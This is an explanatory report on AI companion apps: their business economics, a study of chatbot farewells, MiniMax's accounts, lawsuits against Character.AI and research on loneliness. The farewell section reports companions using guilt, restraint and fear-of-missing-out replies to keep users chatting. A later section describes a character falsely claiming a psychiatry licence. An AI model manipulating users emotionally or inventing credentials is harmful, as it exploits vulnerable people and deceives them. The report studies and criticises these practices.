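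To measure the effect of such replies, the researchers built a companion on GPT-4 and had 1,161 adults chat with it for 15 minutes. Participants then had to say goodbye, and the companion answered either politely or with one of five manipulative replies taken from the audit. Participants could then leave at once or stay up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 American adults read a short exchange that ended in one of the replies and rated, on a 100-point scale, how likely they would be to stop using the app.

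| Type of reply | Example | Share of manipulative replies in audit | Messages after goodbye | Intention to stop using app |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Neutral | "Goodbye and take care" | – | 0.23 | 46 |
| Leaving too soon | "You're leaving already?" | 34% | 0.98 | 48 |
| Emotional neglect | "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 21% | 0.93 | 70 |
| Pressure to respond | "I didn't even get an answer!" | 20% | 1.46 | 60 |
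| Fear of missing out | "I want to say one more thing" | 16% | 3.60 | 43 |
| Restraint | "Grabs you by the arm" | 13% | 1.59 | 74 |
| Ignoring the goodbye | Carries on with the previous topic | 3% | Not tested | Not tested |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some replies used several tactics. The second experiment used a plainer neutral reply, "Okay. That's all for now."

All five tactics kept people talking. Fear of missing out was by far the most effective, raising the average number of messages people sent after saying goodbye from 0.23 to 3.6 and the time they spent from 16 to 98 seconds. The paper describes this as an increase of up to 14 times. In a further experiment with 1,160 people, the tactic worked equally well after five minutes of chat and after 15, so it didn't depend on a long relationship.

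### Curiosity and anger

Afterwards, participants rated how curious, angry or guilty the reply had made them feel, and how enjoyable carrying on had seemed. Curiosity helped explain why people stayed after the "one more thing" message. Anger helped explain why people sent more messages and wrote more words after all five manipulative replies, but not why they stayed longer, which suggests that angry people wrote quick retorts. Neither guilt nor enjoyment explained the increases. In the follow-up experiment, fear of missing out raised curiosity from about 51 to 68 points, while enjoyment stayed at about 57.

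The researchers also read 250 of the conversations in which people had written again. Three-quarters of these people repeated that they wanted to leave, and 43% answered politely. When a companion tried to restrain one person, they told it they might be free "after 8:00 pm EST".

The experiment probably overstates how much of the increase came from manipulation. The neutral reply closed the conversation, while most of the others asked a question or left something unsaid. Some people would also have answered a harmless question about their evening plans, so comparing the replies with such a question would show how much emotional pressure adds. The researchers had also told participants to say goodbye, so participants had not chosen to leave. The evidence on motives is even weaker because it relies on what people reported feeling afterward.

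### Why clingy replies may lose money

Three of the five tactics made people more inclined to stop using the app, and the extra use is worth very little. Even fear of missing out added only 82 seconds. Under the invented figures used earlier for a free user who sees profitable ads, that much extra time at one goodbye a day would raise monthly profit from $1.50 to about $1.53. The company would lose money overall if the tactic shortened the average user's stay by more than about 2%. For a subscriber who sees no ads, the extra time only adds computing costs.

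Appealing to users' fear of missing out looks safer for companies because it did not measurably raise people's intention to leave. But it may stop working once users recognize the trick. According to an abstract of the research from August 2026, in the HBS AI Institute's *The Prompt*, people who sense an intent to manipulate them are less easily drawn in by curiosity.

These results come from people who read one exchange from a fictional app. Someone attached to a companion might forgive or even like a clingy goodbye, but might also tire of hearing it every night. An A/B test that followed real users for several months could measure the effect on churn directly.

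### Designed or learned?

The study cannot show what caused the manipulative replies. Developers might have asked for them in the chatbot's instructions, or training on engagement might have encouraged them. A model might also be imitating clingy lovers in its training text, especially when a user has asked it to play one.

A company that carefully tested its goodbyes for engagement would probably favor fear of missing out, but that tactic appeared in only 16% of the manipulative replies in the audit. Emotional neglect and restraint, which people disliked most, together made up about a third. Chai, which has openly trained its system on user behavior, had the lowest rate of manipulative replies among the five apps that gave any. That counts against the idea that training on engagement inevitably produces clingy goodbyes, and it might even mean that training for retention discourages them.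 However, the researchers reached Chai's chatbots through a programming interface, which may not choose replies the way the app does.

The results for Flourish show that a company can avoid such replies, whether or not anyone designed them, so a company that knows about them and leaves them in place is choosing to keep them.

### The complaint about Replika

On January 28, 2025, the advocacy groups Young People's Alliance, Encode and the Tech Justice Law Project asked the FTC to investigate Luka over Replika, accusing the company of deceptive marketing and manipulative design. Encode called Replika a platform "engineered to exploit users for their time, money, and personal data".

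The marketing allegations are the easier ones to check, because an investigator could compare Luka's ads with the research they cited and ask the company to identify the customers in its testimonials. According to the Tech Justice Law Project's *TJLP, Young People’s Alliance, and Encode File FTC Complaint* (2025), the ads promised relief from loneliness and relationship problems without clinical evidence, and made unsupported claims about language teaching and financial coaching. The groups also alleged that the ads misstated scientific research and included testimonials from people who did not exist, some with real people's social-media handles attached to make them look genuine.

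Groups that filed an FTC complaint against Replika alleged that its companion sends a blurred "romantic" image, and that tapping on it opens an offer to buy the premium version (Chow, 2025, *AI Companion App Replika Faces FTC Complaint*). They also alleged that companions sent messages about upgrading during especially emotional or sexual parts of a conversation.

Sam Hiner, who directs the Young People's Alliance, told Chow that the bots' purpose was to manipulate people into spending more time online. The alleged sales prompts fit Replika's business better than that explanation does, because Luka, its maker, gains more from asking for payment when a user is most emotionally involved than from another hour of free chat.

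Rauh and colleagues' later audit supports some of the criticism. They found more cases of unclear, missing or misleading information in Replika than in any of the other four apps, and saw the companion's avatar in the background of the app's subscription screens. They recorded no erotic content in Replika, but they tested it ten months after the complaint and only as new users, so they might have missed the prompts the groups described.

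Luka did not respond to Chow's requests for comment. In 2024, Kuyda had answered earlier criticism of the chatbot's replies by saying that nobody could anticipate everything people say in a chat and that the technology had improved greatly. That is a reasonable point about unpredictable replies, but it does not explain a sales screen behind a blurred picture, because someone has to build that screen.

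The complaint did not oblige the FTC to act, and the agency's new head, Andrew Ferguson, was unlikely to support it. Writing about targeted ads in September 2024, he had said that regulators should avoid creating categories of "permitted and prohibited emotional responses". An argument about false testimonials would probably appeal to him more than one about emotional dependence.

### Character.AI users revolt

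Companies also have to control costs, which can make the product less engaging. In 2026 Character.AI tightened limits on free use, added many more ads and replaced several models that users liked with a set called PipSqueak 2. 404 Media's *‘Lobotomized’* describes hundreds of angry posts on Reddit and several forums devoted to protesting the changes or finding alternatives. One user called the new model "lobotomized" and generic, and complained that it narrated actions but rarely took part in dialogue. A feedback thread started by company staff drew 1,000 comments, almost all negative.

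404 Media attributes the changes to the high cost of running AI and to increased regulation. Offering fewer models, for example, usually makes it easier to keep expensive chips in use. Users also objected to the heavy promotion of a feature that animates characters in video, and to new content filters and age checks, which have more to do with safety and the law than with saving money.

The reaction contrasts sharply with Character.AI's earlier tests, in which new models, including the first PipSqueak, increased the time people spent on the platform. The second version may be worse, but average time spent can also rise while a devoted minority hates the change. As Luka learned in 2023, people attached to a character may object to any update that alters its personality.

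One popular post was titled "I'm no longer addicted, I guess". If the poster was a free user whose ad revenue did not cover the cost of their chats, Character.AI saved money when they lost interest. If the poster was a subscriber, the company may have lost the monthly fee. Angry Reddit posts do not show which kind of user was leaving, or how many left.

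## Other AI companies that moved towards companions or away from them, 2022 to 2026

Character.AI lost its pre-training team and stopped pursuing general AI in August 2024, although its users were spending hours a day with its characters. We can't tell from one company's history whether the product caused this. Between 2022 and 2026, five other companies combined ambitious research with a companion chatbot or something close to one. Inflection gave up the research and then most of the chatbot business. MiniMax kept both, and xAI, Meta and OpenAI added or planned companion features while spending more on research.

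### Inflection and Pi

Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI laboratory DeepMind, started Inflection in 2022 with the researcher Karén Simonyan and LinkedIn's co-founder Reid Hoffman. The company's stated aim was to create a personal AI for everyone. In May 2023 it released Pi, short for "personal intelligence", a free chatbot with a single kind and curious persona. Pi gave advice and information like an assistant, but it also asked people how their day had gone and remembered some of their answers.

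By June 2023, Inflection had raised about $1.5 billion, roughly eight times what Character.AI ever raised. Most of it came from a $1.3 billion round that month, with Microsoft and Nvidia among the investors. Inflection planned a cluster of 22,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, and in March 2024 it announced a model that it said came close to OpenAI's GPT-4 with 40% of the training computation. It also reported that its chatbot Pi had a million daily users, and that their conversations lasted 33 minutes on average.

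Pi had no subscription and carried no advertising, so S and A in the profit equation at the start of this report were both zero. Each of those 33-minute conversations added costs but no revenue.

Twelve days after announcing the new model, Inflection lost Suleyman, Simonyan and most of its staff of about 70 to Microsoft. Microsoft paid around $650 million, most of it for a non-exclusive license to Inflection's models. Britain's competition authority later decided that hiring a team and licensing its technology could together count as a merger, but then cleared Microsoft's deal. US officials were still examining the same question in Google's deal with Character.AI.

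What remained of Inflection turned to business customers under a new chief executive, Sean White, and limited free use of Pi. White told TechCrunch in November 2024 that the company would no longer compete to build the next generation of models.

Character.AI and Inflection each stopped frontier research when a larger company hired their researchers. They then took different paths, probably because of revenue. Character.AI had subscribers and a huge catalog of characters, so its remaining employees still had a product to run. Inflection's chatbot was admired, but nobody paid for it. The founders of both startups kept their ambitions, and in November 2025 Inflection's Mustafa Suleyman set up a team at Microsoft to work on superintelligence.

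Inflection had raised $1.5 billion and still gave up, which casts some doubt on the idea that a shortage of money alone ended Character.AI's research. But Inflection's investors expected later revenue, and each new frontier model costs more than the last.

### MiniMax's companion app

The best evidence comes from MiniMax, a Shanghai company that published detailed accounts when it prepared to list in Hong Kong. In its draft prospectus, MiniMax describes its aim as AI capable of "performing the full range of human intellectual tasks", which is almost exactly this report's definition of general AI. It trains its own text, video, speech and music models, and also runs a companion and character app, called Talkie abroad and Xingye in China. De Freitas and colleagues included Talkie in their audit of farewells.

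For a while this app was most of MiniMax's business. The figures below come from the company's prospectus. "Training compute" means what it paid cloud providers for training and experiments.

| | 2023 | 2024 | January to September 2025 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Talkie/Xingye revenue | $0.8 million | $19.5 million | $18.8 million |
| Of which advertising | – | $14.6 million | $11.2 million |
| Share of company revenue | 21.9% | 63.7% | 35.1% |
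| Average monthly active users | 2.9 million | 14.7 million | 20.1 million |
| Training compute, whole company | $47.2 million | $140.6 million | $142.4 million |

The app's revenue rose by 39% between the first nine months of 2024 and the same months of 2025. Its share fell from 63.7% to 35.1% because everything else grew much faster, so the fall alone doesn't show a retreat.

The app earned three-quarters of its 2024 revenue from advertising, so it is a real example of a business in which an extra hour of chat can pay for itself. Between those same two nine-month periods, however, monthly users rose by 62% and advertising revenue by only 13%, so monthly advertising revenue per monthly user fell from about 8.9 cents in 2024 to 6.2 cents in 2025.

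Subscriptions did better, more than doubling to $6.6 million. But the 1.4 million people who bought anything in the first nine months of 2025 spent an average of only $5 each in that time, half the price of one month of Character.AI's plan. MiniMax earned about 10 cents a month per active user from all sources combined.

How that revenue compares with the computing cost depends on how long people chatted. In November 2026 Australia's ABC News and the Bureau of Investigative Journalism published an investigation of Talkie that drew on internal documents. Faisal (2026), in *Apple Pulls MiniMax's Talkie From the App Store After Child-Safety Investigation*, summarizes it and puts average use of the two apps at more than 70 minutes a day. That average presumably counts only the days people use the app. If a typical monthly user opens it on ten days, that makes nearly 12 hours a month and revenue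 of a little under one cent an hour. The rough estimate for Character.AI, with most of the text cached, put the computing cost at about 0.7 cents an hour, and real costs are higher, so very heavy engagement earns almost nothing at these rates.

MiniMax's accounts are consistent with this. In the first nine months of 2024, when Talkie/Xingye was the only consumer product with revenue, the consumer group's gross margin was -23.5%, meaning it lost 23.5 cents on every dollar of sales after the direct costs of providing its products. Those costs are mostly inference at MiniMax, and some came from free products such as its assistant, so the companion app itself may have lost less. A year later the group's gross margin was 4.7%, but by then the video generator Hailuo AI was bringing in nearly half of the group's revenue, and MiniMax does not publish a margin for Talkie alone.

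Gross margin also leaves out the cost of finding users. MiniMax spent $84.9 million on promotion in 2024, more than four times the revenue of Talkie and Xingye that year. The company does not break this spending down by product, but Talkie and Xingye accounted for 82% of its new consumer users. Many of those users soon left. In the first nine months of 2025, the two gained 51 million new users, counting each new device or account as a user, but averaged only 20 million active users a month.

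### Who paid for MiniMax's research

In the first nine months of 2025, Talkie's entire revenue would have covered 13% of MiniMax's spending on training compute, and most of that revenue had already gone on inference. If Talkie earned the 4.7% average gross margin of MiniMax's consumer products, it contributed about $880,000 in gross profit over those nine months, which is less than MiniMax spent on training compute in two days.

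MiniMax's business customers, who pay to use its models in their own software, were more valuable. They brought in $15.4 million at a gross margin of 69.4%, which left a gross profit of $10.7 million. That was six times the gross profit of all the consumer products, from well under half as much revenue, but it covered only a fraction of the $142.4 million spent on research. Investors paid for nearly all of the rest, and MiniMax's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) confirms that the company met its cash needs mainly through financing. It held just over $1 billion at the end of 2025 and listed its shares on January 9, 2026.

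This is the main difference from Character.AI, whose total venture funding of $193 million would have paid for about a year of MiniMax's training at the 2025 rate. Depending on a companion app did not visibly reduce MiniMax's research budget. In 2024, when the app brought in almost two-thirds of revenue, research and development spending rose from $70 million to $189 million.

The companion app may have helped in another way, by persuading investors that MiniMax could attract customers. MiniMax emphasizes its user numbers in the prospectus, and in the first nine months of 2025 Talkie and Xingye still had almost three-quarters of the monthly users of its consumer products. Shazeer had hoped that a popular application would attract money for research in the same way. MiniMax built a popular application and then raised money, but the money came from shareholders, and the application soon supplied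 only a minority of revenue.

The accounts also help explain why the company's attention shifted. In the first nine months of 2025, 311,000 people paid for Hailuo AI, spending an average of $56 each. They brought in more than twice as much as the 1.4 million people who paid for Talkie or Xingye. Someone who needs a video for work gets more from a better model and will pay for it. Selling video therefore gives a company a commercial reason to improve its models in general, which selling character chat rarely does.

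### MiniMax in 2026

By the middle of 2026 MiniMax had become a different business. MiniMax's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) reports these changes from the first half of 2025:

| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Total revenue | $30.4 million | $116.6 million |
| Consumer products | $21.2 million (69.7%) | $42.6 million (36.6%) |
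| Model access and business services | $9.2 million (30.3%) | $73.9 million (63.4%) |
| Research and development | $124.3 million | $296.9 million |
| Gross margin | 12.1% | 17.9% |

MiniMax's consumer revenue doubled, which the company attributes to Hailuo AI and unnamed "other AI-native products". According to The Express Tribune's *Apple pulls MiniMax AI chatbot from App Store over child safety concerns* (2026), a Reuters story, the company stopped publishing the chatbots' share of revenue this year. That share cannot be more than 36.6%, and it is probably much less because that figure also includes Hailuo and the other products.

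Selling to businesses has not made MiniMax profitable. In the half-year, it spent two and a half times its revenue on research and development, and its adjusted net loss was $293 million, more than in all of 2025. At least one of its 2025 gross margins must also have fallen. If business services had kept their 69.4% margin, they alone would have produced $51 million in gross profit, but the whole company made $20.8 million. If consumer products stayed at 4.7%, the margin on business services must have fallen to about 25%. MiniMax may have cut prices to win customers, or its consumer products may have gone back to losing money. Either way, business customers can finance research less easily than the 2025 figures suggest.

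MiniMax kept developing companions during this shift. Late in 2025 it updated three language models. M2 and M2.1 were for coding and other work, while M2-her was for Talkie and Xingye. MiniMax says M2-her ranked first in a test of 100-turn conversations. With separate models, the character model can get worse at mathematics, as Meta's did, without making the coding model worse.

MiniMax's founder, Yan Junjie, still talks about general AI. *MiniMax怎样实现AGI？* ("How will MiniMax achieve AGI?"), a Chinese article published by 钛媒体 in November 2026, quotes him as saying that the remaining gap between Chinese and American models is 5%, and that closing it might be much harder than the first 95%.

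### Did Talkie's conversations train the models?

A companion app can also supply data for research, as Character.AI's investors had hoped. The evidence is mixed on whether MiniMax has used Talkie this way. Faisal reports that two patents held by MiniMax subsidiaries describe ways of using conversations like Talkie's to train models, and that company presentations indicate MiniMax uses its data for training. Two partner companies, Together AI and AI/ML API, had publicly stated that MiniMax's models were trained on Talkie conversations, but withdrew the claim when the ABC asked about it. The design company Canva, whose subsidiary offers MiniMax's H3 video model, said MiniMax had told it that Talkie conversations were not used to train those models.

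A patent doesn't show that a company used the method it describes. MiniMax probably used data from Talkie's users to develop M2-her, because Chai and Meta both found such data valuable for this kind of model. Nobody outside MiniMax can tell whether role-play made M2 any better at writing software.

The documents reportedly show that MiniMax wanted the app to "continuously deepen emotional bonds" with users, and told engineers to penalize chatbots in testing if they failed to keep a conversation going. XiaoIce's developers had scored replies in much the same way before 2018. So a company can pursue general AI while optimizing a companion for engagement, quite aggressively if this account is right.

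Outside pressure may now shrink the companion business further. Apple removed Talkie from its App Store worldwide in November 2026, citing sexual content. Prokerala's *Apple removes AI chatbot Talkie from App Store over sexual content concerns* (2026) notes that the app was still on Google Play, where it has more than 50 million downloads. China had tightened its rules on companion apps, including Xingye, in July. But these events came too late to explain the change in MiniMax's business. The app's share of revenue had nearly halved by September 2025, and business customers were bringing in more revenue than all the consumer products before the Chinese rules arrived.

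### xAI, Meta and OpenAI

Large AI companies can add a companion to a model they already built for other reasons. None of the three publishes how much it earns from companions, so their motives are harder to infer from financial accounts than MiniMax's.

**xAI.** Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023 with the stated goal of understanding the universe. On July 14, 2025, five days after releasing its Grok 4 model, the company gave subscribers to the Grok app an animated companion called Ani, a flirtatious young woman drawn in the style of Japanese cartoons. Ani keeps an affection score, which rises when the user is attentive and falls when the user is rude. A high score unlocks more revealing clothes and more sexual conversation. Musk publicly justified companions by predicting that they would raise the birth rate. A simpler explanation is that Ani gave people a reason to buy a $30 subscription, and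 the score gave them a reason to keep it. xAI did not cut back its research. It kept building data centers and raised another $20 billion in January 2026, far more than subscriptions for Ani could plausibly have brought in.

**Meta.** Mark Zuckerberg has given Meta the goal of "personal superintelligence" for everyone, and in June 2025 he created a lab to pursue it. He has defended AI friends by saying that the average American has fewer than three close friends and wants more. Meta's characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger also suit a company that gets nearly 98% of its revenue from advertising. In July 2025 Business Insider described leaked guidelines for characters that message users first, with the stated purpose of improving retention. A character could send one follow-up message within 14 days if the user had already sent it at least five messages, and had to stop if the user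 did not answer. Since December 2025 Meta has also used people's conversations with its AI to choose the ads and posts they see, so it can make money from chats that contain no ads.

In January 2026 Meta announced that it would stop teenagers from using its AI characters until it had a new version with parental controls, though they could keep using its general assistant. The decision had little effect on Meta's business because characters are a small addition to its apps. Character.AI had made a similar decision two months earlier about open-ended chat, its main product. Meta spent about $72 billion on data centers and other equipment in 2025.

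OpenAI's charter commits it to making general AI that benefits all of humanity. In August 2025 Sam Altman said he was proud that the company had resisted some ways to grow faster, such as putting a "sexbot avatar" in ChatGPT. Two months later he announced that ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults from December, on the principle of treating adults like adults. OpenAI postponed this to early 2026, and in March the Financial Times reported that it had shelved the plan indefinitely to concentrate on its main products.

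Companionship is a small part of ChatGPT's use. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), a study by OpenAI researchers and outside economists, classified a large sample of messages and found that 1.9% concerned relationships and personal reflection and 0.4% were games or role-play. These shares understate how much such conversations matter to the people who have them, as the complaints about the loss of GPT-4o showed. The figures also suggest that OpenAI could drop an erotic mode without losing much revenue, since most of it comes from people and companies that use its models for other things.

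### What separates the cases

| Company | Stated goal | Reason given for the product | Share of revenue | General research afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character.AI | Personalized superintelligence | Fastest route to the goal | Nearly all | Stopped in 2024 |
| Inflection | A personal AI for everyone | The product was the goal | Pi was free | Stopped in 2024 |
| MiniMax | AI for the full range of intellectual tasks | To "enrich life" | 63.7% in 2024, then 35.1% | Grew |
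| xAI | Understanding the universe | A higher birth rate | Not published | Grew |
| Meta | Personal superintelligence | Too few friends | Not published | Grew |
| OpenAI | General AI that benefits everyone | Treating adults like adults | None from the shelved plan | Grew |

Character.AI and Inflection abandoned general research, while MiniMax, xAI and Meta continued it alongside companions. Inflection also largely abandoned companionship, and OpenAI backed away from its most explicit version. Other companies have moved towards companions, such as South Korea's Wrtn, which went from a general assistant to interactive stories.

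Neither engagement nor the share of revenue from companion apps distinguishes these groups. People spent about two hours a day on Character.AI and more than 70 minutes on Talkie, MiniMax's companion app, but only Character.AI gave up its research. MiniMax's research budget had its largest absolute increase before 2026 in the year the company depended most on Talkie for revenue.

The companies that kept their research had money from sources other than companion chat. Meta had its advertising business, xAI had Musk's investors, and OpenAI had investors and the world's most popular assistant. MiniMax had the least such money and had to find other customers quickly. Inflection had plenty of money for a while but nothing to sell, which suggests that funding only gives a company time to develop a product that benefits from better models. Character.AI had neither large funding nor such a product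 by the summer of 2024.

Another possible explanation is that Google and Microsoft simply hired the best researchers they could get, and that MiniMax's team in Shanghai was harder for an American company to recruit. If so, Character.AI might have kept its founders and its goal had Google made no offer. But it would still have had to pay for its next model, and the accounts of the only company that published them show that a companion app could cover little of that cost.

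Six well-known companies are also a small and biased sample. A startup that dropped its research plans early, because a character app was easier to sell, would never have become famous as a general AI company. Budgets are also a crude measure of attention. MiniMax could spend more on training every year and still assign good researchers to M2-her who would otherwise have worked on reasoning. Detecting that would require data on how companies assign their staff and chips, which none of the six publishes. None of them cut its research while it was well funded and its companion business was thriving, which would be the clearest sign that companions had drawn a company away from general AI.

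## Lawsuits, evidence of harm and new rules, 2024 to 2026

In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, its founders and Google in a federal court in Florida, less than three months after the founders had returned to Google. Her son, Sewell Setzer III, had died by suicide that February at the age of 14, after ten months of conversations with characters on the platform. Other families also sued, followed by two states. By the end of 2025, Character.AI was withdrawing its main product from teenagers. Much of the litigation concerned harmful conversations and missing age checks, but some of it challenged the business model.

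### What Garcia alleged

Garcia (2024), in *Complaint for Wrongful Death and Survivorship*, accused Character.AI of using dark patterns to make children confuse fiction with reality, and of encouraging them to spend hours a day with its characters. She alleged that the company programmed characters to pass as real people, psychotherapists and adult lovers, and that it marketed the app to children to get their conversations as training data. Her son talked mostly to characters from the television series *Game of Thrones* and paid for the $9.99 subscription. According to the lawsuit, he became withdrawn and wrote in his journal that he could not go a day without one of the characters.

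Garcia also tried to explain why a company would encourage such heavy use while losing money. Relying on press reports, she put Character.AI's operating costs at $30 million a month and its paying subscribers at about 139,000. Each subscriber would have had to pay roughly $215 a month to cover those costs. She concluded that the founders never expected subscriptions to pay for their models. In her view, the app let them pursue general AI and made them more valuable to a large technology company.

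If Garcia is right, engagement served the research instead of replacing it. Google's payment fits her account, but Shazeer had also expected the product to attract money for bigger models, so he may have been too optimistic about revenue. The $30 million probably includes training and salaries, which would make it higher than the cost of the conversations alone.

### The May 2025 ruling

The defendants asked Judge Anne Conway to dismiss the case. They argued that the First Amendment protects what chatbots write, that product-liability law does not apply because the app is a service, and that they owed Sewell no legal duty. The Free Speech Center quotes the company as saying it cared deeply about its users' safety. The company's lawyers warned that a ruling against it could have a "chilling effect" on the AI industry.

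Conway let most of Garcia's claims proceed but made no finding about what had happened. A judge deciding this kind of motion must assume that the plaintiff's allegations are true (US District Court for the Middle District of Florida, *Order*, 2025).

Courts generally don't treat words or ideas as products. Conway therefore allowed product-liability claims only where they arose from defects in the app, not from the ideas expressed in it. Her examples of design choices included the lack of age checks, the lack of ways to report problems or exclude indecent content, and characters programmed with human mannerisms, such as a nervous stutter or "Uhm".

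Conway counted a chatbot's stutter as design, even though a stutter consists of words. By the same reasoning, a reward model that selects replies for retention might also be a design choice, since the company decides what to reward before any conversation begins. But the harm would still reach the user through particular sentences, and a company would argue that the claim was really about speech. Garcia's case ended before a court had to decide this question.

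Conway accepted that Character.AI could defend its users' right to receive speech, but she was "not prepared" to hold that a chatbot's output is speech "at this stage". The defendants had not explained to her satisfaction "why words strung together by an LLM are speech". The law professor Eric Goldman replied in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that stringing words together is the definition of speech. He also considers the line between an app's defects and its expression illusory, because nobody can discuss the defects without discussing what the app does. That objection is strong when the supposed defect is a character's way of talking, but much weaker when it is a missing report button, which expresses nothing.

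In another claim, closer to the engagement loop, Garcia alleged that the company used her son's data to keep his attention so that it could collect more data for its models. Conway was not ready to say that access to the app was adequate compensation for that data. Goldman objected that virtually every business uses customer data to bring customers back and improve what it sells. He has a point, because the same theory could apply to a supermarket's loyalty card as easily as to Chai's reward models. A narrower claim would have to identify what makes this use of data worse, such as the customer's age or how intimate the disclosures were.

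### Settlements without findings

On January 7, 2026, a court filing showed that Garcia had agreed to settle with Character.AI, its founders and Google. ABC17 News reports that the defendants also settled four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas. *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (Nolan, 2026) describes these as agreements "in principle". The Florida court dismissed Garcia's case but gave the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or reopen the case for good cause (JURIST, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, 2026). The filings did not disclose the terms (Jamaica Gleaner, *Google and chatbot maker Character to settle lawsuit alleging chatbot pushed teen*, 2026).

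About a week later, Character.AI and the law center representing the families issued a joint statement promising to keep working together on young people's safety.

No jury decided whether Character.AI's design contributed to a death, and no appeals court reviewed Conway's reasoning. Other judges may follow her ruling but do not have to. The ruling still matters to companion companies because it showed that claims about design can survive a motion to dismiss. When a claim survives, the defendant usually has to hand over internal documents and pay for a long case, even if it expects to win.

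### Kentucky and Pennsylvania

Kentucky's attorney general, Russell Coleman, sued Character.AI and its founders the day after the Florida filing. In the Commonwealth of Kentucky's *Complaint* (2026), he alleges that the company designed characters to entice children "in a manner that prioritizes engagement over child wellbeing". He also alleges that the company knew simulated friendship "would attract, engage, and retain underage users", and that it then used "engagement metrics, behavioral cues, and emotional disclosures" to improve its models and earn subscription revenue.

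Coleman relies mainly on state consumer-protection law, so he has to show that the company's practices were unfair or deceptive, which may be easier than proving that they caused a particular death. He wants the court to order changes to the product, make the company give up its profits from the alleged violations, and impose a $2,000 penalty for each willful violation.

The public version of the complaint contains little direct evidence about engagement. Kentucky blacked out passages that draw on the company's confidential documents, and most of what remains concerns harmful conversations, misleading safety promises and weak age checks. One of the complaint's most serious examples comes from a *60 Minutes* report on Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old from Colorado who died in 2023. She had mentioned 55 times that she intended to kill herself, and the app never notified her parents or sought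 help for her. Character.AI told the program that it had "always prioritized safety for all users", a statement Kentucky calls deceptive.

According to the complaint, Character.AI had over 20 million monthly active users, who spent more than 2 billion minutes a month chatting, or about 100 minutes each. In 2023, Wang had said that people spent an average of two hours a day on the platform. He must have been describing either people on the days they used it or a much more devoted audience. Two billion minutes a month would let about 560,000 people, fewer than 3% of monthly users, chat for two hours every day. If heavy use is dangerous, the danger falls on a small minority of users whose habits are hidden by the average.

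Pennsylvania is suing to stop what it calls the unlicensed practice of medicine, and its suit makes no allegation about engagement. According to the Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026), filed on May 1, an investigator searched the platform for "psychiatry" and chose Emilie, a "Doctor of psychiatry" character with about 45,500 user interactions. When he told the character that he felt sad, empty and tired, it mentioned depression and offered to book an assessment. It also claimed to hold a Pennsylvania license and gave an invalid license number.

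Character.AI declined to discuss the case but told The Inquirer (2026) that it displays "prominent disclaimers" explaining that user-made characters are "fictional and intended for entertainment and roleplaying". Anand, the chief executive, had drawn the same distinction between role-play and companionship in 2025. Although a fictional doctor can claim a fictional license, a user who describes real symptoms and gets a license number in reply may reasonably wonder which parts are fiction.

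The company could have banned such characters earlier. In December 2024 it instead strengthened the disclaimers on characters calling themselves psychologists, therapists or doctors, according to the Commonwealth of Kentucky. Garcia had alleged that supposed mental health professionals were among the platform's more popular characters. If so, a ban would have reduced engagement somewhat, although nobody has shown that this was why the company kept the characters.

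### Teenagers lose open-ended chat

Character.AI changed its product several times before it stopped offering open-ended chat to minors. On the day Garcia sued, it announced a pop-up directing people who mentioned suicide to a hotline, and changes to the models minors used. It also began notifying users who had spent an hour on the platform. Years earlier, XiaoIce's developers had gone further by adding a 30-minute timeout that forced users to take a break.

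In December 2024, Character.AI limited minors to characters that its staff had reviewed. The following March, it offered parents a summary of how long their children spent on the app and with which characters, but not what they discussed. Reporters found that a child could avoid this monitoring by changing the email address on the account. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *We Investigated Character.AI and Found a Horror Show. Now It's Bankrupt*, calls the company's approach to safety "deeply reactive". The company announced the December changes on the day of a lawsuit, which fits that description, though work on them may have begun earlier.

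On October 29, 2025, Character.ai announced that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18 and limit their time on the app until then. The phase-out began on November 24, first in the United States. TechRadar's *Character.ai launches Stories to keep teens engaged* describes the main replacement, Stories. A user picks two or three characters, a genre and a premise, then reads an illustrated story that stops at fixed points and offers three choices. Users can replay a story with different choices and share the endings in the app's feed. TechRadar's reviewer tried a story and found the format restrictive.

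The restrictions make Stories safer. If a prepared story offers three choices at each of five points, it has at most 243 paths, and a company can write and check them all before anyone reads them. It can also reuse them cheaply, like the videos in its feed. More importantly, a teenager cannot confide in a character when they can only choose from three answers. Character.AI still wanted teenagers to come back, but it gave up much of what had let them form a relationship with a character.

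It is unclear how many teenagers lost access. Kentucky alleges that children can still reach open-ended chat by entering a false birth date, and cites the *60 Minutes* researchers, who logged in with a fake age after the announcement. It also alleges that Stories still depicts explicit relationships and violence.

### Loneliness and dependence

In January 2023 Shazeer predicted that Character.AI would be "super super helpful to people who are lonely or depressed". Good evidence supports a modest version of this claim. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), by Julian De Freitas and co-authors, found in a series of experiments that talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness about as well as talking to another person and better than watching YouTube videos. Participants underestimated how much it would help. In a longer experiment, people who talked to a companion daily for a week felt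 less lonely after their conversations, and feeling heard seemed to explain much of the effect.

These experiments measured relief over minutes and days. A person can feel better after every conversation and still be just as lonely a year later, especially if the conversations replace attempts to see friends. Relief also gives people a reason to return, so short-term benefits are not evidence against some users becoming dependent on a companion.

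In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang and colleagues from MIT and OpenAI randomly divided 981 adults into nine groups and asked them to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. Each group had a different combination of format (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice) and topic (personal, impersonal or anything they liked).

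Talking to ChatGPT by voice seemed to reduce loneliness and dependence compared with text, but the advantage shrank among heavy users. Personal conversations left people slightly lonelier than open-ended ones but tended to make them less dependent on the chatbot. In every group, people who used ChatGPT more each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable with other people.

The last result attracted the most attention, but it is a correlation. The researchers randomly assigned the voice and the topic but let people decide how long to talk, so heavy use may have made people lonelier, or lonely people may have talked for longer. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, and participants averaged only about five minutes a day, so it provides little evidence about people who spend two hours a day with a companion character.

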